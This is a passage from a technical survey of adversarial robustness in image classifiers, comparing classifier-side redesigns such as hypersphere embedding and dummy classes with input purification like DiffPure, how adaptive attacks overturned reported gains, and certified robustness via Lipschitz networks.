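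The training loss is therefore

L = −s(cos θ_y − m) + log( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) )

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues used s = 15 and m = 0.2. Suppose an image of a cat has the cosines in the first row below.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosines | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| multiplied by 15 | 10.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.011 |
| with the margin | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

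The margin makes the loss about 18 times as large, so training keeps pulling the features towards the cat vector even though the network already classifies the image correctly.

### What this does to the gradients

Without biases, the length of the feature vector never affects the prediction. Part of an ordinary attack's gradient still only shortens the features. Pang and colleagues regard this part as wasted, and normalising the features removes it.

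They tested this by attacking a network with ordinary training, with and without normalised features in the attack's loss. After one attack step, accuracy was 67.1% without normalisation and 62.9% with it. After two steps, it was 50.4% and 33.8%. The argument behind the test is less clear-cut than the result, because shortening the feature vector can be part of the best attack. For example, with class vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest route from the features (3, 1) to the boundary ends at (2, 2), which is about a tenth closer to the origin.

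Normalisation also affects the weight updates. An ordinary network can reduce its loss on easy images by lengthening their features, and long features then dominate the updates. A normalised network uses the cosine between features and class vectors instead. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, easy images soon stop contributing, and hard ones, which are mostly the attacked ones, have more influence on the updates. Normalising the class vectors also stops their lengths from swinging back and forth during training, which would otherwise happen because attacks turn dogs into cats more often than into planes.

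These arguments concern how well the network trains, so even if they are right, hypersphere embedding would help mainly by producing a better feature extractor rather than by moving the classes farther apart.

### A gain that depends on the attack

Pang and colleagues added the embedding to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same large convolutional network, WideResNet-34-10, for all three. The logit pairing method in the table adds a penalty for differences between the logits of an image and its attacked version. The last column gives the lowest score across the eight attacks in their main comparison.

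| Training | Embedding | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain adversarial | no | 86.8% | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| plain adversarial | yes | 86.2% | 59.4% | 52.9% |
| logit pairing | no | 87.2% | 52.3% | 49.6% |
| logit pairing | yes | 89.9% | 57.7% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | no | 84.6% | 56.5% | 53.6% |
| TRADES | yes | 84.9% | 62.0% | 53.5% |

The embedding adds more than five points under PGD in all three cases, but when judged by the lowest score, it adds 1.7 points in one case and nothing in the other two.

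The PGD attack in the table used the bare cosines, without the scale of 15. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. With bare cosines of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", the probability of "dog" is only 1.35 times that of "truck", so the attack pushes the image almost as hard towards "truck" as towards the much closer "dog". With the scale, the ratio is 90. Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack that used the training loss, including the scale and margin. Under this attack, the embedding's advantage for plain adversarial training fell to 1.3 points with 20 attack steps and 0.9 with 500.

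Their ablation supports the same explanation. Under 20 steps of PGD, normalising only the features added 0.5 points, normalising only the class vectors added nothing, and normalising both added 5.0 points. Either normalisation alone leaves one of the two lengths free, so the network can still produce large logits. Normalising both confines the logits to between −1 and 1, which weakens the generic attack. An ablation with the adaptive attack would have shown whether any of the three steps matters by itself.

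The largest reported gain was on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 4/255 under 50 steps of PGD rose from 31.4% to 39.9%. This result is especially doubtful if the test also used unscaled cosines as logits. With 1,000 classes, even an image whose features match its class vector perfectly would then get a probability of only about 0.3% for that class, and the attack's gradient would be spread almost evenly over the 999 wrong classes.

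### AutoAttack and the angular penalties of 2023

Pang and colleagues also reported AutoAttack scores of 53.2% for WideResNet-34-10 and 53.7% for a network twice as wide, but did not report scores for the same networks without the embedding. A close comparison for the wider network is one with the same architecture that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained with plain adversarial training, stopping before it overfitted. Croce and Hein measured 53.4% for that network, 0.3 points lower than the score with the embedding.

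Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, provide the missing baselines. They also argue that existing adversarial training makes too little use of the angles, and they add two penalties to the loss:

- compactness: θ_y², the squared angle between the attacked image's features and the correct class vector;
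- separation: for each class vector, the largest cosine with any other class vector, averaged over the classes.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-34-10.

| Training | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain adversarial | 51.8% | 51.8% | 0.0 |
| plain, with embedding | 57.5% | 51.7% | 5.8 |
| TRADES | 54.8% | 53.1% | 1.8 |
| TRADES, with embedding | 60.3% | 52.1% | 8.2 |
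| embedding and both penalties | 63.3% | 52.7% | 10.6 |

Under AutoAttack, the embedding by itself slightly lowers accuracy for both kinds of training. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by 0.3 points with plain adversarial training and 0.6 with TRADES. The more a method relies on angles, the more PGD overstates its robustness. Several baseline figures match those of Pang and colleagues to the second decimal, so some may come from the original paper or its networks instead of new training runs.

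Together, the two penalties improve on plain adversarial training by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, but they do worse than ordinary TRADES on CIFAR-10. Fakorede and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalties over repeated experiments but used published settings for the baselines, so the comparison slightly favours the new method.

Their ablation, unlike that of Pang and colleagues, includes AutoAttack. It starts from the embedding without a margin.

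| Penalties | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| none | 51.0% |
| separation | 51.2% |
| compactness | 53.1% |
| both | 52.7% |

The compactness penalty adds 2.1 points. It acts on the features of attacked images, so it directly trains the extractor to keep those features near the right class vector. Spreading the class vectors apart adds 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, and adds nothing when the compactness penalty is already in use.

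### Fixed centres and class vectors from text

Pang's group also used adversarial training on a version of their 2019 classifier, which has simplex centres fixed before training. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.0%, but Croce and Hein measured 43.5%, against 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' original network. It was also less accurate than that network on unaltered images, at 80.9% against 87.1%. The two networks differ in more than their final layers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fixed centres, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

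This network kept 57.1% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, nearly 14 points above its final score. Adversarial training had therefore not removed the misleading gradients that made the original version look robust. This could weaken the training, because attacks that use poor gradients produce easier training images than intended.

A designer could also fix each class vector to a text encoder's output for the class name. Related names tend to get similar vectors, which leads to small margins if the features have a fixed length. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.8, features at either one have a margin of only 0.32, compared with 0.75 in a ten-class simplex. The designer would therefore have to spread the vectors apart. Spreading them evenly would recreate the simplex, but keeping cats nearer to dogs than to trucks would preserve some of the similarities from the text and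 might require less stretching from the extractor. The separation penalty had a tiny effect, which gives little reason to expect much from spreading the vectors.

### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, changed the classes instead of their directions. They noticed that four kinds of adversarial training failed on largely the same attacked CIFAR-10 images, up to 40% of the total. They concluded that requiring a classifier to put an attacked image in the same class as the original is too strict.

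Their network has two outputs for each of the K classes, an original and a "dummy". Training splits the target probability between the two, with most of it on the original for clean images and most on the dummy for attacked ones. If the network predicts the dummy for "cat", the system reports "cat". In effect, every class has two class vectors, and the system assigns an image to a class if either of its vectors gives the highest logit.

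For a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, the dummies raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. Such large gains in both would have been remarkable.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that AutoAttack often stops before it has changed the system's answer. It stops when any other logit exceeds that of the correct class, and the easiest one to raise is usually that of the correct class's own dummy, which the system still reports as the correct class. DAWA lowers the logits of the correct class and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is higher, and succeeds only if the system reports a different class.

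| Images | Training | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain adversarial | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | consistency | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | plain adversarial | 25.0% | 25.2% | 10.6% |

MART is a variant of TRADES that treats misclassified images differently. Consistency training augments an image in different ways, attacks each augmented copy, and encourages the classifier to make similar predictions for the attacked copies.

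The dummies reduced robustness by between 7 and 17 points in every row. The method does raise accuracy on unaltered images, so it trades robustness for accuracy rather than avoiding the trade-off. Yu and colleagues did not re-test the version with TRADES, whose reported gain was only 0.6 points.

### A second branch

*Dual Head Adversarial Training* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds a second branch to a WideResNet-34-10. The two branches share the first block of layers but have separate later layers and final linear layers. A small convolutional network combines their logits. With TRADES, the first branch uses the standard balance between clean and robust accuracy, and the second puts more weight on clean accuracy.

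| Network | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| first branch | 85.0% | 53.1% |
| second branch | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| combined | 86.8% | 55.4% |

This is the largest gain from any of these redesigns under AutoAttack, but most of the added weights belong to a second feature extractor. The method nearly doubles the number of weights and takes 2.2 times as long to train. Jiang and colleagues did not train a single larger network with the same resources, and they did not build an attack for the combining step. On CIFAR-100, where the second branch was smaller, AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.2 points with TRADES and 0.01 points with plain adversarial training.

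In another CIFAR-100 experiment, they trained a ResNet-34 in the ordinary way, froze its early layers, and attached a second branch that they trained on attacked images. The combined network scored 10.7% under AutoAttack, compared with zero for the ordinary network and 26.2% for one trained with TRADES throughout. Later layers can evidently recover some robustness even when the early layers were trained without attacked images. It is unclear how much, because the fragile first branch still contributed to the combined prediction.

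### Maximising the input margin directly

Some losses try to enlarge the input margin itself. For an l-infinity budget, a common estimate of the distance from an image to the boundary with class j is

R = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₁

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how quickly that gap can change as the pixels change. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) penalise every image whose R falls below a chosen minimum. DyART, a later method that needs more computation, searches for the boundary point nearest to each correctly classified training image and penalises the smallest margins most heavily.

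*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) added DyART's components to the simpler loss one by one, using a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the versions that did best under the cross-entropy attack.

| Loss | Unaltered | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
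| same, with a heavy exponential penalty | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

To save computation, the simple loss treats the denominator of R as a constant when it updates the weights. Training can then raise the logit gap, but the gradient doesn't push the network to become less sensitive. Doubling all the logits would double both the numerator and denominator of R and leave the margin unchanged, but with the denominator held constant, R would appear to increase. Larger logits also saturate the softmax, which probably explains how a network could score 49.3% under one attack and 0.1% under four.

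DyART calculates how the margin actually changes with the weights. Brooks and colleagues suspect that this is why it works, since nothing else they tried helped under AutoAttack. If they are right, a larger logit gap does not help unless training also controls the extractor's sensitivity. They did not train the same VGG-16 with plain adversarial training, so it is unclear from the 33.2% whether maximising the margin works better.

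### Where most of the progress came from

The effects of the classifier are small beside those of other changes. All the scores below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at about 8/255.

| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypersphere embedding | 51.80% | 51.65% | −0.15 |
| embedding and angular penalties | 51.80% | 52.69% | +0.89 |
| TRADES loss | 51.80% | 53.06% | +1.26 |
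| second branch | 53.08% | 55.38% | +2.30 |
| different training recipe | 44.23% | 51.80% | +7.57 |
| additional photographs | 53.42% | 59.53% | +6.11 |
| larger network and 50 million synthetic images | 53.42% | 70.69% | +17.27 |

The recipe row compares two versions of plain adversarial training on the same architecture. Jiang and colleagues got 44.23% and Fakorede and colleagues got 51.80%, using different learning-rate schedules and training lengths. A new classifier could therefore appear to gain seven points only because its designers compared it with a poorly trained baseline. TRADES looks nine points better than plain adversarial training in Jiang and colleagues' results, but just over one point better in Fakorede and colleagues'.

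The last two rows start from Rice, Wong and Kolter's network, the best in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison among those trained without additional data or pretraining. These two comparisons are less exact than the others because the architectures and training losses also differ. Results for ResNet-18, a smaller network, give some idea of what data can do without a larger model. It reaches 58.6% with 100 million synthetic training images, compared with 46.7% for the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues. They estimate that the best results without extra or synthetic data had improved by only about one point a year since 2018.

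*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the public leaderboard for this budget, published between 2018 and 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of them, with listed scores from 43.2% for a fast 2020 training method to 70.7% for a 2023 network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) credits the later CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images, and the strong ImageNet results to larger models such as the transformer Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The best ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's comparison scored 27.6% at 4/255, and by mid-2024 the record was close to 60%.

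The CIFAR-100 table on RobustBench shows the same pattern: a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images reaches 42.7% robust accuracy, and its entry lists no change to the classifier. To test classifier geometry fairly at this level, researchers would need to train the same network on the same images with a different final layer, then attack both versions with losses suited to their logits. The comparisons of hypersphere embedding, angular penalties and dummy classes all used much smaller training sets.

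MeanSparse, a later addition to the leading networks, does alter their features. After training, it flattens small variations of each feature around its mean. In June 2024 it set AutoAttack records of 72.1% on CIFAR-10, up from 71.1%, and 59.64% on ImageNet, up from 59.56%. On CIFAR-100 it seemed to raise the leading network's score from 42.7% to 44.8%. But a flattened feature passes on no gradient, and when an attack approximated the missing gradient, the score on RobustBench fell to 42.3%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

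## Tests of defences that alter the input

An input-side defence tries to remove the attacker's change by classifying a transformed image t(x) instead of x. The transformation acts like extra layers at the start of the feature extractor, so the features become g(t(x)) while the class vectors and the boundaries between them stay the same. A good transformation could therefore make the features less sensitive to pixel changes, which redesigning the final layer does not do.

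### Compression, resizing and reconstruction

Guo and colleagues (2018) tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs. Three were routine: cropping and rescaling, storing colours with fewer bits, and JPEG compression. The fourth dropped random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly, and the fifth, image quilting, rebuilt the photograph from small patches of clean images. The best transformation kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack in the paper.

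The defence of Xie and colleagues (2018) enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it at a random position to 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their own attack targeted a small set of these combinations and left the network 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

Other defences rebuild the image with a generative model, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable images. PixelDefend searches within the perturbation budget for the version of the image to which its model assigns the highest probability. Defense-GAN replaces the image with the closest one that a generator network can produce.

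In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found seven defences with masked gradients. Five of them alter the input, and four of those five lost nearly all their robustness.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| best of the five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
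| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which of several levels the value exceeds. Like rounding, it has no useful gradient. For example, rounding to the nearest multiple of 32 turns both 100 and 101 into 96, so the gradient is zero. But rounding can also enlarge a change. It turns 108 into 96 and 116 into 128, so a difference of 8 becomes 32. About half of all pixel values lie within 8 of a threshold where the rounded value jumps, so an attacker allowed the usual change of up to 8 per pixel can alter many of the rounded values.

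For these cases Athalye and colleagues devised the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the real transformation t in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if t had returned the image unchanged. This is reasonable because t(x) ≈ x for a transformation that preserves the picture. The forward pass still needs the real transformation. When they left it out of both passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely.

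Random transformations call for a different technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step the attacker draws n random versions of the transformation and averages their gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(t_i(x))

This reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the system ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN was a partial exception, since BPDA succeeded on only 45% of digits. Athalye and colleagues also searched among the generator's own outputs and found images close to a given digit that the classifier got wrong. Evidently, a classifier can misclassify an image that a generative model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave such images unchanged, so in principle it offers no protection against them. The actual defence reconstructs images imperfectly, which disrupted this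 attack.

### Attacking the transformation and the network together

A common shortcut is to make adversarial examples for the undefended network and check whether the transformation neutralises them. Bafna and colleagues (2018) did this with a defence against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Their sparse Fourier method rebuilds an MNIST digit from only its largest frequency components. They claimed more than 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels, although changing 25 pixels is enough to change which digit people see.

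Every step of the method has a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the transformation and network combined. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

Testing with an attack designed for the classifier alone can greatly overstate a defence's benefit. Suppose an image has two components, fine texture u and coarse shape v, the classifier's score is 10u + v, and the transformation deletes u. The attack puts nearly all its change into u. One unit of that change moves the score by 10.05 without the transformation and by only 0.10 with it, so the system looks a hundred times less sensitive. An attacker who knows about the transformation puts the whole unit into v and moves the score by 1, so the real improvement is only tenfold.

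Tramèr and colleagues found similar problems in two randomised defences for CIFAR-10. One is Mixup Inference, which blends the input with each of 15 other images and averages the resulting logits. The original paper applied it to an adversarially trained network and reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. That attack averaged several finished perturbations, each of which had already failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the gradient through the blending, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

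The other defence, ME-Net, discards many of the pixels at random and estimates the missing ones from the rest. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and averaging each gradient over 40 random masks reduced it to 15%. The classifier inside ME-Net was slightly robust by itself. Even without the reconstruction step, Tramèr and colleagues could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on attacked images. Most of the accuracy that remained under attack therefore seems to come from a feature extractor that had learned from damaged images.

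### Diffusion purification

The most successful input-side defence cleans the image with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced it under the name DiffPure. The method first adds random noise to the image:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. The algorithm then works backwards. At each step the diffusion model estimates the remaining noise, and the algorithm removes part of that noise and usually adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

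Choosing t requires a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place and too much destroys the picture. Lee and Kim (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. As t grew, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until t reached about 200 of the model's 1,000 noise steps and then declined.

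At 100 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use. A change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.06 on that scale, less than a fifth of the noise. But in a linear classifier with equal weights, the attack would still outweigh the noise about tenfold, because an aligned change to 3,072 values has about 55 times the effect of a random one of equal size. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the denoising.

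DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% at 8/255, with a classifier that had not been trained on attacked images. The paper claimed gains over adversarial training of up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet.

### Full gradients and repeated sampling

Those scores depended on the quality of the attack's gradients. Backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which needs little memory but relies on a numerical solver and gives inexact gradients. Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and backpropagated through that directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% under the adjoint attack and 46.8% under Lee and Kim's. It was 63.6% under standard AutoAttack,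 which is poorly suited to random defences.

Later tests computed the gradient through the full chain. The attacker stores only the image from each step and recomputes the rest, which roughly doubles the running time. With this technique, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also varied how many purifications decide the label. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient code and tried two rules for combining ten purifications.

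| Test of DiffPure at 8/255 | Gradients | Purifications per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | adjoint | one | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened chain | one | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | full | one | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | full | average of 50 | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | full | ten, all must be right | 17.2% |

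The strict rule in the last row measures something different from the other rows. An image that the system gets wrong 5% of the time will fail at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. The rule makes sense if an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) say in *DiffHammer* that single-purification tests understate this risk. The strict result is not comparable with the usual robust accuracy of a network without randomness.

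Repeated sampling can also raise a score. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, tested each saved image on 50 new purifications, and measured 61.6%. An attack that stops at its first success may have succeeded only because of an unlucky draw of noise.

The rows for the average of 50 and the majority of ten are the best estimates, and they agree within the sampling error of tests on 510 and 256 images. DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy, somewhat below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' original network keeps under AutoAttack. The drop from the reported accuracy was steeper on ImageNet, where DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier at 4/255 went from 40.9% to 22% in Du and colleagues' test of 100 images.

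Kassis and colleagues also used an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.1%, even with majority voting over 128 purifications. These changes can exceed 8/255, so this result does not contradict the 40%. The attack also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier to 0.8%, so the weakness is not limited to purification.

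### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Purification does not seem to work mainly by restoring the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers usually smooth or redirect a small change to the input instead of reversing it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knew the purifier's random draws, and concluded that the defence relies on randomness to evade attacks and has little ability to purify. That attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one, so the experiment is better evidence of how the defence works than of how secure it is.

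The trade-off is clearer in GDMP, a variant that guides each denoising step to keep the result similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity.

| Guidance | Unaltered | BPDA | PGD through the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

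Guidance helps with ordinary images because it preserves detail, but it evidently preserves the attacker's change too. BPDA almost entirely misses this weakness. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities*, this is because BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged, but diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the gradients are poor. JPEG compression and simple blurring fit that assumption much better.

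Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack through the denoiser makes the denoiser itself produce images that the classifier misclassifies. Their theorem confusingly describes the attacker as optimising the denoiser's parameters, although the weights stay fixed. The underlying point is still sound, because a denoiser is a neural network and its output can be sensitive to small changes in its input.

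### Recent denoisers and their tests

Designers of newer purifiers still report very high scores. MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.7%. Computing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 25.8% under majority voting, well below DiffPure's.

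In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to clean images using both the pixels and a wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from coarse structure. They then retrained the classifier on the cleaned images. On CIFAR-10 they reported 83.3% accuracy under PGD and 84.1% under the one-step attack. All four attacks are variants of the fast gradient sign method, and the paper describes no adaptive attack that follows gradients through the denoiser. The stated test budget is 0.05, or about 13/255. An accuracy of 83.3% at that budget would far exceed that of the best adversarially trained networks at the smaller budget of 8/255. An attack on the combined system would probably lower the score sharply, as it did for the sparse Fourier defence. The defence also depends partly on retraining the classifier, without which accuracy under PGD was 74.8%.

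Two other recent papers test their defences more carefully. *NADD* (2026) averages its attacks over 20 random samples, but uses approximate gradients where full ones are infeasible to compute. *TARO* (2026) includes the smooth attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduces the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%, and reports substantially higher accuracy for its own method. In both papers, the defence's designers ran the tests. These results need independent testing too, because DiffPure's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points once other teams attacked it.

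Attacking a diffusion purifier is slow because it takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on one took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues had already warned against counting this slowness as a strength, because a defence that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust.

### Comparison with redesigned classifiers

Defences that alter the input failed for much the same reasons as those that alter the classifier. Rounded pixels and saturated softmaxes both leave an attack with no gradient, and designers often tested both kinds of defence with attacks that left out part of the system. Weak attacks also made some combinations with adversarial training less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarially trained ME-Net was 32% accurate under attack, while the same architecture exceeds 40% with adversarial training alone.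 Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding.

The next table compares results on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 for systems trained without attacked images.

| Defence | Part it changes | Reported | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed class centres | classifier | 24% | under 0.5% |
| output codes | classifier | 57% | under 5% |
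| PixelDefend | input | 46% | 9% |
| energy-based purifier | input | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| MimicDiffusion | input | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| DiffPure | input | 70.6% | 42.8% |

The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 random steps that tend to move the image towards higher probability under its model. Its poor result shows that taking many random steps is not enough by itself to make a defence robust. DiffPure is the exception in the table, and no redesigned classifier trained on ordinary images has come close to its re-tested score. This fits the evidence from frozen features and collapsed networks, since a purifier changes how the combined system responds to pixels.

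A redesigned final layer takes almost no computation to run, whereas DiffPure with 100 denoising steps and 50 purifications needs 5,000 passes through the diffusion model to label one image. Repeating the purification recovers some of the accuracy lost on ordinary images. In Du and colleagues' sample, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.1% accurate, one purification lowered this to 89.0%, and averaging 50 raised it to 93.3%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 90% to 77% or 81% depending on the classifier. Fixed class centres lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, say that designers must also adapt input transformations to each type of data, such as images or audio.

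A purifier can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, which most defences that change the classifier cannot do, but it needs a diffusion model trained on suitable images. When Du and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on pictures of food, robust accuracy was 7.7%. It was 37.9% with a model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and 35.5% with the same kind of model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

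The best argument for altering the input is that a single purifier helps against more than one kind of attack. At an l2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy in Du and colleagues' test. Lee and Kim list 78.8% under AutoAttack for a network of the same architecture that others had adversarially trained for that budget with additional data. DiffPure's designers did not have to choose a norm in advance. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, can even give a provable guarantee.

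The evidence for changing the classifier is strongest in networks that are already robust. In these networks, a penalty that keeps attacked features near their class vector has raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about two percentage points, without adding computation when the network is in use. Purification tends to harm such networks. Lee and Kim placed a diffusion model in front of an adversarially trained network with 69.0% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell to 58.2% with 100 noise steps and to 53.0% with 200, probably because losing image detail hurt the network more than weakening the attack helped it.

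## Guarantees of robustness from the classifier side and the input side

Robust accuracy measured under attack drops when someone finds a better attack, and both families of defence have lost most of their reported gains this way. A few defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof of robustness.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate for an image x is a radius r together with a proof that no change of size r or less alters the predicted class. The proof covers every such change, including ones that no attack has tried. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certified prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

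Proofs can fail to cover images that are in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true figure, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *LiST* (2026) writes this out:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Robustness and certifiability are different properties. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny. A deep network may be hard to fool but still impractical to certify, because checking a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast in every case. Two methods that scale to ImageNet avoid the exact problem, one by restricting the network's layers and the other by adding noise to the image.

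### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Dividing the feature margin by the extractor's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for any network. Multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change gives an upper bound on that constant, but in ordinary networks this bound is so large that the certified radius is far too small to be useful. Designers can avoid this by building the extractor from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

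A linear layer multiplies the length of a change in its input by at most the layer's largest singular value. If that value is 1 in every layer, Lip(g) is at most 1. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the layer bounds stays close to the true constant. ReLU also has a constant of 1, but it discards negative values, which weakens the gradients that reach the early layers in training. Many of these networks instead sort pairs of values, which keeps every value.

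Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which keeps them only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula to turn freely learned parameters into an orthogonal matrix. The third restricts the optimiser to orthogonal matrices.

If the feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius equals the feature margin, which is the smallest value of (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖ over all rival classes j. Suppose an image has features (0.5, 0) and the classifier has no biases.

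| Class | Class vector | Logit | Gap to cat | Distance from cat's vector | Gap / distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.45 |

No change with an l2 length below 0.158 can alter the prediction. Researchers usually test these networks at l2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.141), 72/255 and 108/255, so this guarantee covers only the smallest.

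A large logit gap is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is controlled. Brau and colleagues moved one CIFAR-10 photograph towards the decision boundary of an ordinary ResNet-56, and the logit gap fell from 10.2 to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

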